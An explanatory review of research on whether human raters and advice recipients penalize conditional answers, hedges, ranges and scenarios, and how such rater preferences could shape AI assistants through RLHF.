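# Do human raters penalize conditional answers when they judge advice?

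## What is a conditional answer, and how does it differ from a hedge?

A conditional answer, also called a branching answer, ties different forecasts or recommendations to stated conditions ("if X, do A; otherwise, do B"). Lawyers and doctors give such answers every day, and AI assistants can too. Whether assistants do so depends partly on raters, the people who compare or score AI answers, because developers train assistants on their judgments. Raters are usually paid and usually don't need the advice themselves. If they mark conditional answers down, assistants may learn to give one flat recommendation even when the right advice depends on something the assistant doesn't know. Most of the relevant research is about hedges, which signal doubt ("I'm not sure, but") without saying what the answer depends on.

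A small design firm might ask an assistant whether to sign a three-year office lease or keep renting by the month. One client, whose contract is about to run out, brings in more than half of the firm's income, and the lease makes sense only if that client renews. The firm mentions the client and the contract but doesn't say whether the client has renewed. The assistant could reply in at least six ways.

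| Form | Reply | What the firm gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | "Sign the lease." | An action |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but you should probably sign the lease." | An action and a vague signal of doubt |
| Probability or range | "There's a 60 to 80% chance that signing is the right choice." | The amount of doubt, but not its source |
| Conditional answer with a bottom line | "If your largest client renews, sign. If it doesn't, keep renting by the month. Renewal seems likelier than not, so if you have to decide today, sign." | The deciding fact, an action for each case, and a default |
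| Conditional answer without a bottom line | "If your largest client renews, sign. If it doesn't, keep renting by the month." | The deciding fact and an action for each case |
| Clarifying question | "Has your largest client renewed its contract?" | The deciding fact, but no advice yet |

The single answer conveys the least information, but people still infer a lot from it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 participants hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. Trivia about capital cities is very different from advice about an office lease, but an owner who reads "Sign the lease" may well take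 it as confident advice, whether or not the assistant had grounds for confidence.

A hedge tells the reader that advice is uncertain, but not precisely how uncertain. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A number is more precise, but it still doesn't tell the reader what the advice depends on. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that signing is right at 70%, and signing is right exactly when the client renews. The 70% is then just the chance of renewal. An owner who already knows whether the client is renewing should be sure whether to sign, so the 70% no longer applies. The conditional answer, "sign if the client renews, and otherwise don't," still gives that owner the right advice.

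A hedge describes how confident the assistant is, while a conditional answer describes how the right choice depends on the facts. The assistant can be certain about both branches of a conditional answer. If it doubts one of them ("if the client renews, you should probably sign"), the reply is both hedged and conditional. Because a reply can have either feature without the other, a study that counts hedges has not counted conditional answers.

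*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) draws a similar distinction in linguistics between epistemic uncertainty, where we lack the information to tell whether a statement is true, and hypothetical uncertainty, where doubt remains even if we know whether the statement is true. The lease example fits this distinction reasonably well, since an owner can be certain that "if the client renews, sign" is good advice and still not know whether to sign.

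Hedges can also contain the word "if," so a better test of a conditional answer is whether it gives different advice for the case in which the condition fails. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, suggests "If my sources are correct" and "If my calculations are correct" as natural ways to express uncertainty. These are hedges because they concern the assistant's own reliability and no advice follows for the case in which the sources or calculations are wrong.

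"Assuming your client renews, sign" passes half of that test, since it names the condition but doesn't say what to do if the client doesn't renew. Assistants reply this way fairly often when they notice that information is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports on how research agents, AI systems that search for material and write up an answer, handled questions that lacked key information. Most often they answered without noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking the user.

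The closest thing to a formal definition comes from work on ambiguous questions. In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define a condition as a set of constraints that must hold for an answer to be correct. In their example, the answer to "Who was the king of England in 1688?" is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. Each of the 200 questions in their dataset comes with a list of conditions, an answer for each condition, and citations. Their conditions clarify what an ambiguous question is asking. The lease question isn't ambiguous, but its conditional answer has the same form.

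Researchers often use other words for these forms or group several of them together. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, use "hedge" for "offering options without fully committing to either", which is close to a conditional answer without a bottom line and quite unlike "I'm not sure, but". *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot properly answer. Its grading instructions count a request for clarification as abstention. They also allow abstention to include a reply that acknowledges a question's ambiguity and then answers each possible reading, so a complete conditional answer can be graded the same as no answer.

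OpenAI's own ranking of outcomes has a similar hole. It puts a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. "If the client renews, sign; otherwise rent by the month" has no obvious place on that scale, because it is confident about both branches and silent about which one will apply. (The ranking comes from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on August 18, 2026, and the main changes listed there concern other matters.)

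### Facts the user has, and facts nobody has

The lease question has two versions that the assistant can't tell apart. In one, the client has already renewed and the owner forgot to mention it. The renewal is then a user-side condition, a fact that the user knows or can check but the assistant doesn't know. In the other, the client will decide in the spring, so the renewal is a future condition, an event that nobody can know yet. A scenario answer is a conditional answer that describes several ways the future could go.

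This resembles the standard distinction in statistics between aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of extra information would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. But the boundary depends on the point of view. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, in the lease example, if the client's board has already voted, the owner may be able to turn a future condition into a user-side one with a phone call before the landlord's deadline.

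The same reply helps the owner differently in the two cases. An owner who knows about the renewal can pick the branch of the conditional answer that applies and get a definite recommendation. The bottom line adds nothing, and could get in the way if it rests on a wrong guess about the renewal. A clarifying question would lead to the same recommendation one message later. When the client has yet to decide, a clarifying question doesn't help, because the owner can only reply that nobody knows. The conditional answer is still useful as a plan for the spring, but the landlord wants a signature now, so the owner needs the bottom line or some way to put off the decision.

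There is also reason to expect raters to treat the two versions differently. With a user-side condition, the owner knows which branch applies, but a rater who knows nothing about the firm can't tell, so an answer that is exact for the owner may look evasive to the rater. With a future condition, neither of them knows whether the client will renew, so the rater's reaction is probably a better stand-in for the owner's. This is an inference, and raters may behave differently.

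Users often leave out context that an answer depends on. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?", where an answer about antioxidants would be no use to people with certain health conditions. The paper sampled 3,580 queries from five language-model evaluation datasets, and three models all classified 1,881 of them, a little over half, as needing further context. Some of that context concerned only the length or format the user wanted, but some concerned budgets, diagnoses and ages, which are user-side conditions that can change the advice.

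### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habits

Raters influence assistants indirectly, through comparisons used in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual set-up. A rater sees a conversation and two possible replies and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". For training, developers commonly reduce that mark to a choice of A or B, so a rater who slightly preferred "Sign the lease" counts the same as one who found the conditional answer useless. The choice is also relative, so both replies may be good or both may be bad.

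Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and a reply and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It doesn't use the raters' reasons unless developers collect them separately. In the last step, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers adjust the language model itself so that its replies score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers replace the rater with an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or score replies, which is easier to scale up but may pass on its own biases.

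Suppose raters chose the single answer six times out of ten on many questions like the one about the lease. A reward model that fits those choices would, other things equal, score single answers somewhat higher. The language model would then get a slightly higher reward each time it left out the second branch. Over many rounds of training, a slight preference among raters, if one exists, could become a strong tendency in the model.

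It also matters who does the rating. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and it is still an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the replies. That choice could determine the result for user-side conditions. A rater who had made up the design firm could also decide whether its client had renewed, and could judge the conditional answer as the owner would.

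Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters undervalue clarifying questions because they judge only the next reply and never see the better answer the question would have led to. They propose having raters answer the question and read the assistant's response before choosing. This problem should affect conditional answers less, because raters see all of the advice at once.

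### Choosing, liking and deciding

"Do people penalize conditional answers?" covers three questions. The narrowest is how often raters choose a conditional answer over a single answer to the same question. That share, measured over many comparisons, is the conditional answer's win rate, and RLHF trains models on such choices. The second question is whether users like conditional answers less. Their preferences can differ from raters' because users have a decision to make and often know things that raters don't. The third is whether users make better or worse decisions with a conditional answer, which depends on what they do and how it compares with what they should have done.

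How much someone likes a reply can differ from how much it helps them. The owner of the design firm might find the branching reply tiresome, call the client anyway, and avoid three years of rent on an office the firm can't fill. Or the owner might admire the reply for its thoroughness but, without a clear recommendation, hesitate until the landlord finds another tenant. In both cases, raters who never meet the owner could choose either reply. A branching reply sometimes deserves a lower rating, such as when it sets out both branches after the owner has already mentioned the renewal.

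Some evidence on hedges suggests that raters may not always favor replies that help people make good decisions. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI helper. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the helper sounded sure of its right answers and hedged its wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. Yet in the preference datasets the researchers examined, hedges were slightly more common in replies that raters had rejected than in those they had chosen. The comparison is loose, since the raters and the players were different people reading different texts. It also covers only hedges, because the researchers sorted replies by their expressions of certainty and doubt and did not separate out those that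 gave different advice for different cases.

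## Do people prefer advisers who sound certain?

If raters disfavor hedged AI answers, they may be showing the same preference for certainty that people have long shown with human advisers. In Price and Stone (2004), *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave probabilities that were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

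Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The advisers in these experiments differed only in how extreme their probability estimates were, so the experiments didn't test hedges like "I'm not sure" or conditional answers.

The heuristic seems to depend on listeners not finding out who was right. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* that earlier research found that people prefer overconfident advisers, at least when they can't easily get feedback on accuracy. Most raters of AI advice are in that position. For example, someone who compares two answers about the design firm's lease will never find out whether the client renewed.

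Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a higher "need for cognition", roughly a taste for effortful thinking, leaned more toward the overconfident adviser. The two traits aren't identical, but these results make it hard to assume that hiring thoughtful raters would remove the bias.

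### Unsure advisers and uncertain forecasts

An adviser can sound unsure about a definite forecast ("I'm not sure, but the Cubs will win") or sound sure about an uncertain one ("There's a 57% chance that the Cubs will win"). Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated these two kinds of uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. For each game, they read advice that supposedly came from a different person. The researchers based the advice on betting markets, so it was always good.

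The researchers varied the form of the forecast and, in all but one of these studies, whether the adviser sounded confident. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). A researcher who produces population projections quotes many of the results in a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

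| Wording | Rating compared with a plain, definite forecast |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but..." | Worse |
| "...will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am X% confident that..." | About the same |
| "...are more likely to win" | No worse |
| A range of total points instead of one number | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that..." | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that..." | Better |
| "I am very confident that..." | Better |

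Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own predictions. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When the first adviser gave a definite forecast and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second. When the roles were reversed, 16.2% did, so more than four in five people chose the adviser who gave a probability in both arrangements. This choice is fairly close to the side-by-side comparison that raters make, although it involved human advisers and baseball instead of an AI and a lease.

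Participants penalized advisers for doubting themselves, but mostly didn't penalize forecasts for being uncertain. So despite the confidence heuristic, an honest adviser doesn't have to choose between accuracy and approval, and can give a 57% chance in a confident voice without being penalized. By the same logic, an assistant could drop "I'm not sure" and keep its probabilities. A study that counts both as "uncertainty" could miss a penalty that applies to only one of them.

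"Probably" doesn't fit this account well. "The Cubs will probably win" means much the same as "the Cubs are more likely to win", yet participants marked down only the first. The reason may be that "probably" sounds like a comment on the speaker's own confidence while "more likely" describes the teams, although participants rated "I am X% confident", which also describes the speaker, about the same as a definite forecast. A number may make doubt look like the result of analysis. Small differences in wording can determine whether people penalize an uncertain answer, and "you should probably sign the lease" uses the wording that participants marked down.

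The 2018 results also conflict somewhat with those of Price and Stone, whose students preferred the adviser with the more extreme numbers. But the findings partly agree, because people in both sets of experiments liked forecasts that leaned clearly one way. Falcão and Komaromi report in INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school magazine, that participants in the 2018 studies viewed chances such as 73% or 85% more favorably than chances near 50%, because the higher numbers seemed more informative. It is still odd that these participants rated "a 57% chance" above "will win", which leans further. The blog post raises the possibility that forecasts stated with complete certainty lack credibility. That seems plausible for baseball, where people know that favorites often lose.

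If so, people may want the most informative forecast they can still believe. Whether they prefer certainty or doubt would then depend on how predictable they think the matter is.

### Do people act on uncertain advice?

People can rate an adviser highly without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to measure how far people followed advice. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half or more of them, depending on the study, also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true answer. In the football studies, for example, the model might predict 45 total points, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and they earned a bonus for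 accuracy.

People followed the advice more when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In the largest of these, with 3,842 participants, people chose the model's number 33.1% of the time when they saw an interval and 30.4% when they didn't. With or without an interval, most participants preferred their own guesses, even though the model's were more accurate.

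The effect was roughly twice as large in a study in which people guessed how 100 earlier respondents had answered survey questions, such as whether they preferred politics to sports. Participants chose the adviser's number 34.8% of the time without an interval and just under 41% with one. A 95% interval did no better than a narrower 75% interval. Participants also thought the same best guess was more accurate when it came with an interval. They may have cared more that the adviser seemed to have thought about uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there was.

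That would also explain why Gaertig and Simmons found that the effect of adding an interval didn't depend on whether participants received good or random advice. An interval can therefore make bad advice more persuasive too, so readers can be wrong to trust an answer because it looks careful.

In another study, people estimated the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States by a given date. The researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first guess toward the adviser's number, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 140,000, sees a forecast of 150,000 and settles on 145,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Adding an interval to the forecast raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.52. But among people whose first guess already lay inside the interval, the weight fell from 0.43 to 0.37, perhaps because they took the range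 as permission to keep their own number. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, and the studies as a whole showed no such drop. Still, an answer that lists several possibilities could also give people an excuse to keep their initial view.

Every interval in these studies came with a best guess. The studies show that people don't mind extra information about uncertainty when they still get a number to act on, so the findings are more relevant to conditional answers that give an overall conclusion than to those that don't. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that in medicine, people may tolerate uncertainty less and prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to their forecast.

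### Should the adviser have known?

Most of these participants were forecasting events that hadn't happened yet. In a conference talk, *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) propose that the type of uncertainty explains much of the disagreement in earlier research. They suggest that people prefer a single number when the answer seems knowable (epistemic uncertainty) and a range when it seems to depend on chance (aleatory uncertainty).

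In their first study, 299 people compared two financial advisers. One predicted that an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other predicted $5,000 to $7,000. Participants rated which estimate was more credible, accurate, honest and so on, and how knowable or random they thought the return was. Those who saw the return as more random leaned more toward the range. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 across this scenario and two others, about contractors' bids and climate projections.

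A correlation can't show which way the influence runs, so the researchers next tried to change how random the uncertainty looked. They showed 700 people a stock's past performance in either absolute terms, meant to make it look knowable, or relative terms, meant to make it look random. Participants then judged five job candidates whose forecasts of the stock's price ran from exactly $575 to a range of $495 to $655. People who saw the random-looking chart preferred wider ranges, both in rating candidates and in choosing one to hire. Two further experiments, about a legal settlement and a weight-loss program, used articles to change how random the uncertainty looked. Three of the four comparisons were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance.

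The last study took place between two games of the 2023 NBA Finals. Some of the 199 participants evaluated people who had watched the earlier game and reported its total score, while others evaluated people who were predicting the total for that night's game. Both groups saw the same answers, from exactly 203 points to a range of 140 to 260. Participants judging reports of the finished game thought less of people the wider their ranges were, while those judging predictions preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

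Giving a range for tonight's basketball game suggests that you understand the sport, but being vague about a game you have just watched suggests that you weren't paying attention. Readers might judge conditional answers in a similar way. If the design firm's client will decide in the spring, an answer that covers both outcomes may seem realistic. If the client has already decided, the same answer may make the adviser seem not to have checked, although a fair reader wouldn't expect an assistant that can't see the firm's email to know. Rude and colleagues tested only single numbers and ranges, so their results don't show whether raters would be that fair.

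Their account also has trouble explaining Gaertig and Simmons's survey study. The 100 respondents had already answered, so someone could look up the correct number, yet intervals still made the advice more persuasive. The cases differ in at least two ways. The survey study measured whether people followed the advice, not how credible they found the adviser, and participants had no reason to think that the adviser had seen the answers. The second difference may matter more, because people could be reacting to whether this particular adviser ought to know the fact rather than whether it can be known at all.

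### What happens when the forecast turns out wrong?

Raters usually judge advice before anyone knows how it worked out, but users live with the outcome. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied how outcomes affect an adviser's credibility. They followed up on experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in which forecasters had called an event improbable and it then happened. Forecasters who had used a number such as 20% kept more credibility than those who had used the word "unlikely".

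Collins and Mandel asked 258 people to imagine that a financial adviser had told them a large rise in a stock was "unlikely" or "likely", or had about a 20% or 70% chance of happening. Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and that it had worked out well or badly. The researchers repeated the experiment with 601 people and slightly different numbers.

Being right mattered most. In the larger experiment, average credibility was 5.50 when the forecast fitted the outcome and 2.61 when it didn't. Whether the adviser used a number or a word mattered only for low probabilities. If the stock rose after all, participants thought better of an adviser who had given a number, as in the earlier research, but if it fell, they thought better of one who had said "unlikely".

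This is because people judged the adviser by what they thought the forecast recommended. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets credit when the stock falls and blame when it rises. "About a 20% chance" is a less clear recommendation, so the adviser gets less of either. "Unlikely" conveyed a recommendation much better than a probability. Participants in the second experiment translated it, on average, as 48%. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the recommendation was and whether it had paid off, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no relation to the adviser's credibility.

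Vagueness can reduce the blame an adviser gets when advice fails, but it also reduces the credit when advice succeeds. A conditional answer could have a different effect, since it makes a clear recommendation for each case. An owner who followed "if the client renews, sign" could judge that recommendation on its merits and ignore the other, or might remember only that the assistant had told the firm to sign. Neither experiment included conditional advice, so both possibilities are guesses.

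### Hedged advice from an AI

Studies of AI advice have also focused on hedges. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people judged factual claims and matters of opinion. They rated their belief from 0 to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in detail and expressed low, medium or high confidence. One hedged response, about the host city of the 2016 Olympics, began "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro".

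Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted people's beliefs but were less effective at getting them to switch sides. Surprisingly often, people moved away from the AI's position. This was more likely when the AI expressed low confidence, and it often happened because people had misread which side the AI was on. Hedging can therefore make a message harder to understand as well as weaken it. This problem could be worse for branching answers because they contain more than one message, but the researchers didn't test any.

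The experiment measured persuasion, not satisfaction. Wu and colleagues cite another experiment, by Xu and colleagues, in which users were more satisfied, trusted the AI more and performed better when it expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it sounded too unsure or too confident. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the result suggests that users like a middle level of confidence best, much as Rude and colleagues found for forecasts of an upcoming game. It doesn't support the idea that users are simply happier with plain advice.

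It is less clear whether hedges help people make better decisions. Kim and colleagues compared confident AI answers with ones that began "I'm not sure, but", and later papers describe the results differently. Wu and colleagues say the hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, say people accepted the AI's answers less often overall, with no gain in accuracy. In both accounts people relied less on the AI, but a general fall in reliance helps only if the AI is wrong often enough.

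Poelitz and colleagues directly tested whether it matters which answers are hedged. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece to an AI that can't see the target pattern, and the AI picks a piece and places it. The 210 participants took the person's role and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. When they saw the AI's original messages but not its board, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones.

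The researchers then rewrote the messages to include a precise description of the piece and, when they knew the AI had chosen wrongly, an expression of doubt. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of correct ones. But a real assistant can't tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance, participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

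The puzzle resembles the lease question in that the person knows something the AI needs. When the AI describes its choice precisely ("I placed the blue piece with two loops"), the person can compare it with the piece they had in mind. A bare hedge only gives them a reason to worry. "Sign if the client renews" is like the precise description, since it names something the owner can check and doesn't rely on the assistant to judge when it is likely to be wrong. This is a reason to expect conditional answers to help users more reliably than hedges do, but not a reason to expect raters to prefer them, because the people in this study already knew the answer when they judged the messages.

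### From uncertain advice to conditional advice

None of these experiments compared a single answer with a conditional one. Conditional advice such as "If the client renews, sign; otherwise, keep renting by the month" expresses no self-doubt, the feature that did worst in the 2018 studies. If people penalize only advisers who sound unsure, they should not penalize this advice.

But the uncertain advice in those studies nearly always favored one option. A 57% chance that the Cubs will win is still a reason to bet on the Cubs. A conditional answer without an overall recommendation doesn't help someone choose if they don't know which condition applies. For that reader, it is closer to a 50% forecast, which people liked less because it was less informative. A rater who knows nothing about the firm could therefore give the answer a lower score without disliking conditional answers in general,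 and adding an overall recommendation might remove much of that penalty.

People sometimes complain about conditional advice. Falcão and Komaromi write that MBA students often ask professors to avoid probabilities, "it depends" and "if-then" constructions, and to give them a single answer or a simple model. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* gives a first-hand account of similar requests from local planners, who usually want one population figure for each year, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected officials. These are anecdotes, but the requests come from people who have to use the advice. The requests also group probabilities with conditions. In the experiments, people often rated probabilities at least as highly as definite forecasts, so what people request may be a poor guide to what they choose. The same could be true of conditions, or conditions could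 be what bothers them.

Much expert advice comes without conditions, and this may be because conditions let clients test an expert's competence, rather than because experts have learned that clients dislike them. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) presents this explanation in an economic model where an expert can recommend an action outright or add the condition under which to take it. The condition makes the advice more accurate if the expert is competent, but it also gives the client a way to find out whether the expert is competent.

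Suppose a consultant tells the design firm to sign the lease if its client renews. If the client renews and the lease still proves a mistake, the owner has good reason to doubt the consultant's understanding of the business. If the consultant had just said "sign", the same failure would be weaker evidence against them, because they never said what the advice depended on. An expert who has much more to lose from a fall in reputation than to gain from an equal rise does better to leave the condition out. On this account, experts could withhold conditions even from clients who would value them, so the shortage of conditional advice from human experts isn't good evidence that people dislike receiving it.

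## How do people react to advice that sets out several outcomes?

An adviser who can't predict what will happen can describe several ways things might go, which planners call scenarios. A full scenario answer also says what to do in each case. Most experiments leave that advice out, so their scenarios only partly resemble conditional answers.

In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people a record of past values and a statistical model's forecasts, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. People then made their own forecasts, alone and in groups. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) write in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* that the scenarios made people more confident in forecasts they gave as ranges. Advocates of scenarios hope instead that a vivid picture of two extreme futures will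 make people less confident by reminding them how much they don't know.

### Useful, according to the people they misled

Goodwin and colleagues then tested whether scenarios improve decisions. They asked 68 business students on a forecasting course to plan production for six phones and tablets. For each product, the students saw a chart of weekly demand over the past 20 weeks, forecast the next week's demand and decided how many units to make, with a total limit of 750 units. One group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong wording.

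For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and economic conditions that might raise demand. The pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. If the company couldn't settle it soon, production might stop, and if customers found out, demand would probably fall. The outcome of the dispute is a future condition, but neither scenario gave a sales figure or said how much to produce, so the students had to work out a number from the two descriptions.

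| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |
| "Scenarios were useful for constructing forecasts" (1 to 5) | – | 4.38 | 4.25 |

Students who read scenarios made worse forecasts and production plans, yet rated the scenarios as useful and found them realistic and clear.

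The reason seems to be how people read charts. The researchers had created the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. People tend to see a trend in such noise and forecast too high after a good week. Scenarios strengthened this tendency. On the less noisy charts, for every 10 units that the last week's demand was above average, forecasts rose by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students attended to the scenario that matched the latest data point and discounted the other. The scenario about good reviews would seem to be coming true after a good week, and the one about the supplier after a bad week.

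The groups' plans appear to have differed because of poor forecasts rather than trouble with the planning itself. When the researchers substituted forecasts from commercial software and adjusted the plans to use all 750 units, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The scenarios had almost no chance of helping in this experiment, though, because demand followed a formula that no supplier or reviewer could affect. Anyone who took either story seriously was likely to become less accurate. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier might be the most important thing to know. The ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because the students didn't compare the scenarios with any other kind of advice. The experiment does show that people can be satisfied with scenarios that have just made their decisions worse.

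### How one scenario affects another

A second scenario can also change how people read the first. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, ran two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming a given scenario would come true. Some people saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite. People who saw both made more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because it describes a different future.

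A conditional answer presents its branches side by side, so it may lead to the same error. After reading how badly things could go without the client, the owner of the design firm might overestimate how well things would go if the client stayed. If the answer gave an income figure for each branch, the owner would have less to imagine, so the contrast might be weaker.

Scenarios can also make people more willing to accept a single forecast. *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2023) reviews earlier research and finds mixed evidence on whether scenarios help forecasters. Scenarios could lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but they also made people more willing to accept a model's best guess. The researchers' own experiment had broadly similar results. Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that people were slightly more likely to follow a number when it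 came with a range. If the same holds for conditional answers, the branches could make an overall recommendation more persuasive, whether or not it is sound.

Another experiment is more favorable to scenarios. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of possible futures. This was largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

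Choosing a robust strategy is a reasonable response to uncertainty, so it is hard to say that these people misused the scenarios. Such a strategy isn't always the best one, since it may give up a lot in the most likely future to avoid disaster in an unlikely one. The results may differ from those of the production experiment because the tasks differed. Goodwin's students needed a single number, and two opposing stories gave them no sound way to reach one, whereas Gong's participants needed a plan that would work in several possible futures, and scenarios are good for that. The owner of the design firm is closer to the students if the only choice is whether to sign, and closer to Gong's participants if the landlord will consider a lease that the firm can end early.

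### A doctor who lists the possibilities

Doctors often have to advise patients before they know what is wrong. The disease is already present, but neither doctor nor patient can identify it until the test results arrive. Meanwhile, the doctor can admit to not knowing or list the possible diagnoses.

In an experiment summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise and colleagues had 71 parents read about a doctor's visit with a child. Medical Xpress (2018) paraphrases the three versions as "I'm not sure which disease this is", "it could be this disease or this other disease", and "it is most likely this disease". Parents who read the first version thought the doctor was less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow instructions. Parents responded about as well to the list of possible diseases as to the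 single most likely one.

So parents penalized a doctor for admitting doubt but not for naming several possibilities, much as the sports fans in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments penalized "I am not sure but" and accepted a range. This is encouraging for conditional answers, but the experiment divided only 71 people among three groups, so it could have missed a modest penalty for the list. All three doctors were also uncertain. Without a fourth who simply named a disease, we can't tell whether parents penalize a list compared with a single, unqualified diagnosis.

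*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 111 members of the British public each watched two videos of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. In one video, the doctor didn't acknowledge any uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the other, the doctor expressed uncertainty in several direct and indirect ways and discussed other possible diagnoses.

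An estimated 64% of people (95% confidence interval 55 to 73%) preferred the more uncertain doctor. Like raters, they saw both versions before choosing. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and competence didn't differ significantly between the videos. The more uncertain version worried people more, by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but some of those it worried more chose it anyway because they wanted the full picture. Among those who disliked it, one participant objected to "too many 'what ifs'" and another felt that the doctor had "flip-flopped".

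It isn't clear what the majority liked, however. The uncertain videos combined lists of diagnoses with open expressions of doubt, so the experiment doesn't repeat Bhise's comparison. When explaining their preference, people most often said they wanted to be better informed, which suggests they may have chosen the more detailed explanation despite the uncertainty. The participants were also older and better educated than the British public. Even so, if people strongly disliked hearing about several possibilities, more of them should have preferred the confident doctor.

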